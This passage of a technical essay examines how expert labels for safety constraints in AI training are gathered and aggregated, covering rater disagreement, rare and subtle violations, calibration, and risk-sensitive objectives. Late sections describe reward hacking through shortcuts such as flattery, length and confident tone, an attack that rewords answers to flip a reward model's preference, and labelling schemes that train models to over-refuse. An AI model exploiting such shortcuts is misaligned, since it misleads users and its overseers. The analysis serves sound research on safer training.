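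A constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, although Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the raters contradicted one another. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, their ratings of the same answer never match, while ratings paired at random would match about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1. This is roughly what happened on the boundaries factor, which concerns whether the model makes its limits clear. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a 4. The ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the raters agreed a little on which answers were better. They mostly disagreed about the threshold for an acceptable answer, which is the zero point that a constraint label is supposed to supply.

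The figures for harm are low for a different reason. Most answers scored near the top of the scale, so there was little real variation for the raters to agree on. Kappa was low in Kruthof's data for the same reason. The direction of the scale is also somewhat unclear, because the published rubric gives 5 to an answer with no foreseeable harm, but the paper's text treats rater C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm. The rubric's version is more plausible, since on a reversed scale C would have considered the average answer close to lethal. But that would make C the strictest rater on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which is harder to reconcile with Jafari and colleagues' description of C as demanding in general.

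### Where the psychiatrists differed, and why

Jafari and colleagues conclude that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement as the average distance between each rating and the mean rating for the same answer. This distance was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. It was slightly larger, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The pattern is more striking among the ten answers that divided the raters most, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

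In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed it if it couldn't. Expert B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, expert A required only that the answer not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

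The rubric allowed both readings. It describes a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", and many answers probably did only the second. If the form had instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each half, A and C could probably have agreed on both facts about nearly every answer. They would still have disagreed about whether a model must always identify itself, but that is a disagreement about which rule to adopt, which a team can discuss once, before labeling begins.

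Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and each rated every answer only once, so each rater's own consistency is unknown. They also judged single replies to people they did not know. Expert B pointed out that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, and that each rater might be imagining a different patient.

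### Do narrower rules bring agreement?

The best comparison is another study of suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians filled in a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. Each conversation gets five verdicts based on these items, and the worst item determines each verdict, so a warm tone can't make up for failing to mention a crisis line. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Alpha was 0.77, and all three agreed on 336 of the 450 verdicts.

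That agreement is far higher than any in the psychiatrists' table, but the form may not be the only reason. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. The conversations also varied more in quality, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Clinicians gave "high potential for harm" in 24% of ratings and "best practice" in 31%.

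The remaining disagreements were often serious. The most common was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which occurred in about 7% of verdicts (32 of 450, inferred from the published counts). Disagreement was highest, at 34%, on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care. That verdict covers crisis resources, barriers to seeking help and coping strategies, so it requires more judgment than checking whether the chatbot asked a particular question.

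Other medical studies also found more consistent ratings on specific questions. When a second actor played the same patient in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), ratings on items written for a particular case were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings, although only ten scenarios were repeated. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal-health professionals agreed moderately on whether answers were correct (weighted kappa 0.45) and hardly at all on how well the answers communicated (0.14).

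A short rating scale doesn't ensure agreement by itself. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), ten psychiatrists read answers to 38 questions about escitalopram, an antidepressant. They marked "agree", "unsure" or "disagree" for three statements, one of which was that the answer gave no harmful recommendations. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.110. That low figure may partly reflect a lack of variation, since the psychiatrists judged about 84% of the answers safe, and it combines safety with accuracy and completeness. Still, the word "harmful" leaves each expert to set a threshold.

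Legal experts show a similar range. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether a cited authority supported a stated proposition. On one dataset, all three agreed on nine of ten shared citations, many of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. With only ten cases, the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Agreement was low in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged whether a simplified legal text had kept its legal meaning (alpha = 0.10).

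In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that invented AI systems complied with one article of the EU's AI Act. Each of the 120 descriptions received three ratings. Alpha was 0.651, and rose to 0.786 when two raters were excluded, one consistently harsh and the other consistently generous. Like the psychiatrists, the raters differed in how strictly they applied the same rule.

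A long list of criteria also doesn't guarantee that experts will capture what they care about. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Scores from detailed expert rubrics put the two in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. The higher-level work was usually longer, and about two-thirds of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The study tested how well each method ranked quality, which a constraint label doesn't try to do.

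Experts therefore disagree much less about narrow constraints that name something a reader can find in the text, though they can still disagree about borderline cases. Suppose the patient who forgot last night's tablet writes at four in the afternoon, and the assistant tells her to take it now and tonight's at the usual time. Two pharmacists accept the answer because they read the rule as forbidding two tablets at once. The third objects that she will take two doses within a few hours.

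### Two experts against one

A training set needs a label for this answer. Suppose the pharmacists also score its acceptability from 1 to 5, and give it 5, 5 and 1. The most divided item in *AIReg-Bench* had the same pattern.

| Method | Label for this answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable | The dissenter saw a danger that the others overlooked |
| Mean score | 3.7 out of 5 | A possible danger looks like middling quality |
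| Any-expert veto | Violation | Training penalises a good answer |
| Retained distribution | One-third "violation" | Nobody decides what to do about it |

The mean is the least suitable for a constraint. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give the same 3.7, although all three experts would find the answer tolerable. A rater who uses the ends of the scale also has more influence than one who stays near the middle.

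Letting any one expert veto an answer catches more violations than a majority vote, but it also rejects more good answers. Suppose each pharmacist independently misses 20% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. In 10,000 answers with 50 violations, a majority of three would flag about 45 of the violations and 72 good answers. A veto would catch nearly all 50 but also flag about 1,420 good answers. With ten pharmacists, a veto would reject 40% of the good answers, and a model trained on those labels would probably learn to refuse.

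Independence is a doubtful assumption when one expert has a stricter standard than another. If a score of 2 counts as a failure in the psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries, C failed 332 of the 360 answers, so a veto would have rejected at least that many. A rated every answer 3 or higher, so B would have decided the majority vote on those 332. The mean rating over all answers was 3.2, which is a pass.

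Keeping the distribution of verdicts preserves the disagreement. When one of three pharmacists rejects an answer, the target in the single-answer loss for constraint labels becomes $v=1/3$ instead of 0 or 1, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(s)=1/3$, a score of about −0.69. With the boundary at zero, the model still treats the answer as acceptable, as a majority vote would, but the team can move the boundary later. To withhold any answer that at least a fifth of pharmacists would reject, it would set the boundary at about −1.39. The team can't tell from the fraction alone whether one pharmacist always objects to such answers or all three are unsure, so the dataset should also record who gave each verdict.

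### Settling the disagreement or keeping it

Experts usually settle disputed cases by adjudication, in which they discuss the case or a senior colleague decides it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports expert agreement of kappa 0.85 after reconciliation, though a figure taken after discussion is bound to overstate how far the experts agreed independently. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, a doctoral-level psychologist was among the three raters of every conversation and was outvoted in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide instead of the majority would have changed very few labels. Feedback between rounds didn't visibly raise agreement either. Alpha was 0.81 after the first set and 0.77 after all three, though the feedback may have prevented a larger drop.

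Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that longer discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgment, that one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer. Their argument is convincing on whether a chatbot must announce that it is an AI. It applies less to the anticoagulant dispute, because the pharmacists can look up how far apart two doses must be. They should then put the number of hours into the rule so that they don't have to meet to settle the next borderline answer.

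Sharper instructions also helped in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where it had been hard to get expert annotators to agree. The paper describes telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions as a key improvement.

Where the experts' standards differ for good reasons, a team can keep them separate, as Latham and Moharrami do with two groups, and give each pharmacist's standard its own cost model and limit. Each model would learn from consistent labels, but only from one pharmacist's, and a pharmacist who gives nearly every answer the same label provides little to learn from. Someone also has to choose the limits, which again raises the question of whose standard should prevail.

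Jafari and colleagues favour methods that preserve disagreement. They recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they start, that teams compute reliability for each factor before deciding how to combine labels, and that contested cases lead to more cautious behaviour or human review. They also point to jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual annotators would judge an answer and developers choose whose judgments count. These recommendations are sensible, but Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model on their labels, and Latham and Moharrami's results are theoretical, so neither group has shown how often a policy trained this way would violate a constraint.

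### Experts or trained non-experts?

If experts disagree, their labels may not be worth the price. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues valued the time of most of their lawyers at $125 an hour, and the median comparison took just under two minutes, which comes to about $4 per comparison. The trained annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. One lawyer's comparison therefore costs as much as roughly 6 to 40 of the annotators' comparisons, though the tasks were very different.

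No published experiment appears to have spent the same amount on each kind of labeller and compared the resulting models. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the available pool, beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. This suggests that quality matters more than volume, but the annotators weren't domain experts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models and automatic metrics often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can still improve them. For satellite and aerial images, *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) reports that one earlier study found experts did not consistently label better than non-experts, while another found experts were often necessary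 at the edges of objects and in ambiguous regions.

Whether several non-experts can replace one expert probably depends on whether the non-experts make the same mistakes. Suppose a trained non-expert misjudges 30% of answers about missed doses, a pharmacist misjudges 5%, and nine non-experts cost about as much as one pharmacist. If the non-experts' mistakes are independent, a majority of the nine is wrong about 10% of the time, which is much better than one non-expert but still worse than the pharmacist. If they all make the same mistake because none of them knows that two doses of this drug within a few hours are dangerous, voting doesn't help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested reward models with label error rates from 5% to 38% and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, but it used simulated annotators with random errors, so its results can't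 show the effect of a shared gap in knowledge.

A narrow rule also makes expertise less of an advantage. Once the pharmacists define doubling as two doses within a stated number of hours, a careful non-expert can apply the rule to most answers and refer the doubtful ones to a pharmacist. The medicines team could test this cheaply by giving pharmacists and non-experts the same few hundred answers, including known violations, and comparing how many violations each group catches per dollar.

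## What does preference data miss when violations are rare?

Pharmacists who agree on every label can still label only the violations that turn up, and ordinary preference data contains very few. Suppose the medicines team samples two answers to each of 10,000 missed-dose questions, and 0.5% of answers advise a double dose. The probability that exactly one answer in a pair is a violation is

$$2\times 0.005\times 0.995\approx 0.00995,$$

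so about 100 of the 10,000 pairs contrast a violation with a compliant answer. If the team instead draws its prompts from everything patients ask, and only 2% of them concern missed doses, there will be 200 missed-dose pairs and about two such contrasts. Roughly one dataset in seven would have none.

Even these counts are optimistic, because they assume violations are spread evenly over the questions. If the assistant advises a double dose half the time on 1% of missed-dose questions and never on the rest, the overall rate is still 0.5%. But among the 10,000 missed-dose pairs, only about 50 now contain exactly one violation, and another 25 contain two. If it always gives this advice on 0.5% of questions, 50 pairs contain two violations and no pair contrasts a violation with a better answer. Labellers may also prefer the violation. If they choose the warm double-dose answer in 30 of 100 contrasting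 pairs, those 30 labels train the model towards the violation and partly cancel the effect of the other 70.

### Why the averages look fine

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss are both averages over pairs. If a reward model scores the violation two points higher in both of the contrasting pairs, reversing that gap lowers the loss on each pair from 2.13 to 0.13, but it lowers the average over 10,000 pairs by only 0.0004. Lowering the loss by 0.001 on each of the other 9,998 pairs, perhaps by judging tone slightly better, would reduce the average more.

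Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the failure either. If a reward model ranks 70% of 10,000 test pairs correctly, the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points, and getting both violation pairs wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points. To detect the failure, the team would have to report accuracy separately on pairs in which exactly one response contains a violation, and two pairs are too few for that.

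A few pairs can still matter a great deal. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two public safety datasets after reversing the labels of a small fraction of the pairs, chosen because they seemed to teach safety most strongly. The models' scores on a public safety test fell sharply, while their scores on ordinary chat barely changed. Reversing the same number of random pairs had little effect on safety. The experiment shows that a good chat score is little evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that two pairs would be enough, because the data was full of safety examples.

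In the same work, removing a few pairs that seemed to teach safety poorly improved the safety score, but removing more brought no further improvement. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of rare, informative borderline cases. An automatic filter could easily discard the medicines team's two useful pairs as outliers.

Reinforcement learning generates new answers during training, but rare violations limit it too. If 0.5% of answers to missed-dose prompts advise a double dose, and training samples 16 answers per prompt, as in the rubric experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, only about 8% of those prompts would produce any double-dose answer. On the other 92%, even a perfect grader with a severe penalty would have no double-dose answer to penalise.

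### A shrinking supply

Successful training makes violations harder to find. If training cuts the violation rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, a pharmacist who wants 100 violations has to read about 200,000 answers instead of 20,000. But if patients ask a million missed-dose questions a year, the assistant will still tell them to take a double dose about 500 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point that alignment makes bad answers so rare that testing almost never finds them, but they still occur in public use.

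Dai and colleagues ran into this problem after one round of Safe RLHF training. Most of the safety prompts they had taken from public datasets no longer exposed problems, so from the second round they turned to red-teaming, deliberately provoking the model into bad answers.

A model may occasionally give a bad answer to a prompt it seems to handle well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. A language model trained for the purpose judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% produced at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

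Some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. A pharmacist should therefore confirm rare violations before the team trains on them.

### Adding violations to the data

Red-teaming elicits violations in the model's own words. A pharmacist might pose as a patient who insists that her doctor told her to catch up on missed tablets. If such prompts raise the violation rate to 20%, about 32% of random response pairs contain exactly one violation, so the team needs only about 310 pairs to get 100 of this kind.

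Pharmacists can also write the violations, for example by changing the dosing sentence in a good answer. This is quick, and the two answers differ only in the violation, but the model might never have phrased the advice that way. Lowering the probability of a sentence the model would rarely write doesn't necessarily lower the probability of the violations it does write.

Another option is to search real traffic more efficiently. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, did this at OpenAI to train a classifier to detect undesired content. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. They used a form of active learning, in which they scored a large random sample of traffic with the current classifier and then chose texts for human labelling. They chose some texts at random,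 some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Combining texts that a classifier scored highly with random texts yielded up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling alone, and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times. At 22 times the rate, a pharmacist would find 100 double-dose answers by reading about 900 answers instead of 20,000. The high-scoring texts provide most of the obvious violations, but the random texts are still needed to find kinds of violation that the classifier doesn't recognise.

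Checking the labellers also requires correcting for how rare violations are. If 0.5% of answers are violations, a labeller who marks every answer compliant is 99.5% accurate. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%, instead of a random sample.

The team can also give the few known violations more weight in the loss. With two contrasting pairs among 10,000, a training batch of 64 pairs has about a 1% chance of containing one. If that pair has 50 times the weight of each other pair, it makes up 44% of the total weight in its batch, but training still uses only two examples of the violation. Reweighting helps most when the dataset contains a varied set of violations. It also multiplies the effect of a wrong label.

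### The cost in calibration

Adding violations changes how common they are in the data, so a classifier trained on the result will overestimate their probability in use. Suppose it learns from equal numbers of violations and compliant answers and reports a probability $q$ that an answer is a violation. The corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})},$$

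where $\pi$ is the violation rate in use and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the rate in the training data. Here the rates are 0.005 and 0.5, so the correction divides the odds by 199. A reported probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 199 gives odds of about 0.045, or a probability of about 4%.

| Reported by the classifier | Corrected for a 0.5% violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 2% |
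| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 50% |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the pharmacists consider one missed double dose as bad as 50 needless referrals, the assistant should withhold any answer with a corrected probability above about 2%, which corresponds to a reported probability above 80%.

The correction also matters in training. It moves the score boundary between compliant answers and violations by $\log 199$, or about 5.3 points. If a team uses uncorrected scores as costs in a Lagrangian method, the average cost looks too high, the penalty keeps rising, and the assistant may start refusing good questions.

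The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that the violations and compliant answers are each typical of those seen in use. Red-teaming and active selection break this assumption because they also bring in unusually difficult compliant answers. It is safer to set the threshold using a random sample of real answers labelled by pharmacists, but at a 0.5% violation rate, 2,000 such answers contain only about ten violations.

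Reward models and DPO don't output the probability of a violation, so they have no probability threshold to correct. But training on too many double-dose pairs can still teach the model to avoid the phrase "two tablets" altogether.

### Do the added violations resemble real ones?

Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets performed poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer and often included worked examples. They also had a language model write examples for the rarest categories, which helped when people labelled and inspected them. But performance got worse when they added twice as many unchecked synthetic examples as there were labelled ones. They also warn that a classifier can learn a template and treat any sentence of the form "X is hateful" as hateful. A classifier trained on violations that three pharmacists wrote could similarly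 learn to recognise the pharmacists' writing style.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewrites of a request, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A patient's rambling question might produce a mistake that a pharmacist's tidy version almost never does. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an active search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in use and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

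The medicines team can test this by training a classifier only on written and red-teamed violations, then measuring how many naturally occurring ones it catches. If it catches 90% of new written violations but 40% of natural ones, the written set is a poor substitute. The few natural violations are probably more useful for this test than as extra training data.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

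Some training methods change the objective instead of the data. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average reward $R$ with the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R\le \text{VaR}_\alpha(R)\big],$$

where $\text{VaR}_\alpha(R)$ is the reward at the boundary of that worst fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, that applies this to each prompt, so training improves the worst fraction of answers instead of the average one.

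Suppose compliant answers earn a reward of 1 and violations −9, and 0.5% of answers are violations. The average reward is 0.95, barely below the 1 that a perfect assistant would earn. The worst 5% of answers consists of the 0.5% that are violations and another 4.5% that are compliant, so its average is

$$0.1\times(-9)+0.9\times 1=0.$$

The violations now lower the objective by 1 point instead of 0.05.

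Entropic risk keeps every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. In one common form, with $\eta>0$ setting the strength, the objective is

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta R}\big].$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the same assistant scores about −0.10. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the score returns to the ordinary average of 0.95.

Neither objective creates violations to learn from. In the example with 16 answers per prompt, the worst 12.5% is two answers, and on 92% of prompts both are compliant but dull or clumsy, so most of the extra training pressure would improve style.

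*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) tests both kinds of objective in preference learning. In the standard version of its method, the policy competes against a copy of itself, and an answer's value is its average probability of being preferred to the copy's answers. The new version replaces this average with CVaR or entropic risk, so an answer's value depends more on the opposing answers it does worst against. The same change can be made to the DPO and KTO losses, but the main experiments use IPO, a relative of DPO that, like BFPO, sets a target for the gap between two answers.

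The training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the evaluation, a policy won on a prompt only if a language model judged its answer better than the other answer and a learned cost model judged it safer. The table gives the win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each of four groups, with the published spread.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Preference and safety labels disagree | Serious violations | Mild violations |
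|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 33.8 ± 9.7% | 57.2 ± 5.7% | 50.8 ± 7.0% |
| Entropic, setting 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5% | 37.1 ± 8.6% | 54.8 ± 6.3% | 48.8 ± 6.3% |
| Entropic, setting 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 40.3 ± 8.9% | 60.9 ± 4.8% | 53.6 ± 7.1% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1% | 37.2 ± 8.9% | 56.5 ± 5.6% | 49.4 ± 8.1% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6% | 34.2 ± 9.0% | 56.8 ± 5.4% | 48.6 ± 8.7% |

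The prompts where the labels disagree are the most relevant to expert constraints, because a labeller preferred the less safe answer. The best version gained 6.5 points on these prompts, but the spreads are larger than the gain. Each group has 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is only 12 or 13 prompts. On prompts with serious violations, three of the four risk-sensitive versions, including both CVaR versions, did slightly worse than the average objective.

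Horwitz and colleagues conclude that their method makes models more robust without reducing average performance. The stronger entropic setting ranked first in all four groups, which is promising but doesn't support a general claim about risk-sensitive training. On the worst 25% of the prompts with conflicting labels, results ranged from 6.4 points better than the average objective to 1.5 points worse, and the version that did worse also used a different training algorithm.

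A win also shows only that one answer was safer than the other, so both could be violations. And unsafe answers are common in PKU-SafeRLHF. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these objectives would reduce a violation rate that starts at 0.5%.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Eventually violations may become too rare to count. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where ordinary sampling is impractical. At $10^{-7}$, a team would need about ten million answers to expect one violation. Estimates are also hard to judge at that level, because a forecast of zero would be wrong by only one in ten million. The paper therefore proposes a scoring rule designed for small probabilities.

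Angell and colleagues estimate the rate on a single prompt by making violations more common and then correcting for the change. They alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sample $k$ answers $y_i$ from it, and compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i\mid x)}\,v_i,$$

where $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the original model, $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the altered one, and $v_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the altered assistant advises a double dose in 20% of its answers and the original does so in 0.01%, each violation counts on average as 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 100 violations, where the original model would probably have produced none.

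The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The comparison is less certain at that level, because the reference sample of 10,000 answers would contain only one violation on average. The method would also give the medicines team violations that the original model could have written, which pharmacists could use as rejected answers. The method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out many commercial models.

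Jones and colleagues instead estimate how likely the worst prompt is to elicit unwanted behaviour when a model receives many more prompts than anyone tested. For each test prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

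Suppose the line for missed-dose questions gives a violation probability of 0.1% for the worst question in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two-thirds. Extending the line gives about 4.6% for the worst question in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

In the main test, a language model wrote prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, and the method forecast the probability of a specified harmful answer. When it used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

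The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecasts are therefore usually useful but occasionally very wrong, and a team can't tell in advance which ones will be wrong.

In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. A keyword check is a crude substitute for an expert's judgment, but replacing it would require a pharmacist to label hundreds of answers per question.

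Even when no single question looks dangerous, the combined risk can be high. If each of 10,000 questions has a 0.01% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and none extends beyond about a thousand times the number tested. If doctors begin prescribing a new anticoagulant with a different dosing schedule, a forecast based on last year's questions no longer applies.

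## What does preference data miss when violations are subtle?

A model can also fail to learn from a violation that is in its training data. Suppose the pharmacists settle their dispute about late doses by requiring a minimum number of hours between anticoagulant tablets. The answer they disagreed about tells the patient to take last night's tablet now and tonight's at the usual time, which breaks the rule. A second answer tells her to skip the missed tablet and take tonight's as usual. Both answers are polite and clear, and only a reader who counts the hours will notice the violation.

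Training can fail to correct subtle violations because the labeller overlooks them, the reward model does not represent them, or the policy update does not reduce them.

### Violations that labellers overlook

Suppose 60% of labellers notice the violation and choose the compliant answer, while the other 40% choose at random. The compliant answer wins 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry score gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4$, or about 1.39. A friendlier greeting that four in five labellers prefer would produce the same gap. Collecting more labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

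Labellers who miss the violation may lean towards one answer rather than choose at random, because "take it now" can sound more helpful than "skip it". If a share $q$ of labellers notices the violation and a share $t$ of the rest prefers the compliant answer anyway, that answer wins $q+(1-q)t$ of the time.

| Labellers who notice | Score gap if the rest choose at random | Score gap if 70% of the rest prefer the violation |
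|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| 60% | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| 5% | 0.10 | −0.69 |

A negative gap means the violation gets the higher score. In the last column, this happens when fewer than about 29% of labellers notice the violation.

The effect on the policy also depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. As Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of the compliant answer over the violation by

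$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of labellers who prefer the compliant answer. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=1$, the factor is 4. If every violation fared this way, a violation rate of 0.5% would fall only to about 0.13%. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about a million. A small $\beta$ can therefore rescue a weak preference, but it also magnifies a mistaken one. If only 44% prefer the compliant answer, as in the 20% row of the last column, the violation becomes about 11 times as likely relative to the compliant answer.

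There is little direct evidence on how often preference labellers miss subtle violations. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the answer a participant had chosen for the other one, and participants detected only 9.0% of the swaps. The experiment tested whether people notice a change to their own choice, not whether they notice violations, but it suggests that many preference choices rest on a shallow reading.

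*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes several reasons why labellers' choices may not reflect what they prefer. Labellers short of time rely on superficial features, and those who are unsure still have to pick an answer. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever quality stands out, and a detail such as the number of hours between two tablets rarely does. One remedy the paper recommends is to ask about specific qualities separately, as constraint labelling does.

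Automated judges also miss more violations when they are subtle. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), one judge found 71% of unsupported passages in one dataset, but 42% of those that annotators had marked only as subtle. On another dataset, it found 91% of contradictions created by inserting a sentence and 32% of those created by replacing one. A wrong dosing sentence in an otherwise good answer resembles the contradictions created by replacement.

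The medicines team can test how often its labellers notice violations by mixing 100 known ones, each paired with a compliant answer, into their ordinary work. The number of correct choices will overstate how many violations they noticed, because labellers who miss one can still choose the compliant answer by chance. If they choose it 80 times and guess whenever they miss the violation, they noticed only about 60. Asking them afterwards whether either answer broke the dosing rule would give a better estimate.

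### Shortcuts in the reward model

Even if every labeller notices the violation, the reward model has to infer what they noticed from their choices, and it may learn an easier explanation instead. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) defines shortcuts as features such as length, agreeable tone or flattery that correlate with people's choices in the training data but aren't what people wanted. If most of the chosen answers agree with the user, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding agreement. It then ranks answers badly when the better one disagrees, as when a patient writes "I should take it now, shouldn't I?" and the correct answer is no.

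Length is the most common shortcut, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which also reports that DPO learns similar shortcuts at higher training budgets, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages a policy to replace hedged answers with confident ones. In medicine, the hedge may be the correct part of the answer. If a violation lowers an answer's score by 1.39 points, and a confident tone and extra detail raise it by 1.5, the answer still scores higher than one with none of these features.

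Some of this evidence comes from deliberate attacks. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model scored "August 2, 1776" above "July 4, 1776" as the answer to when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The order reversed after the researchers added a warning to the first answer that it might be harmful and a sentence to the second calling it helpful and safe. In other tests, GPT-4o reworded both answers, targeting the words that most affected the score, until the preference flipped. Such a search can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters. The added warning also may not be neutral, since it could reasonably make a reader trust the answer less.

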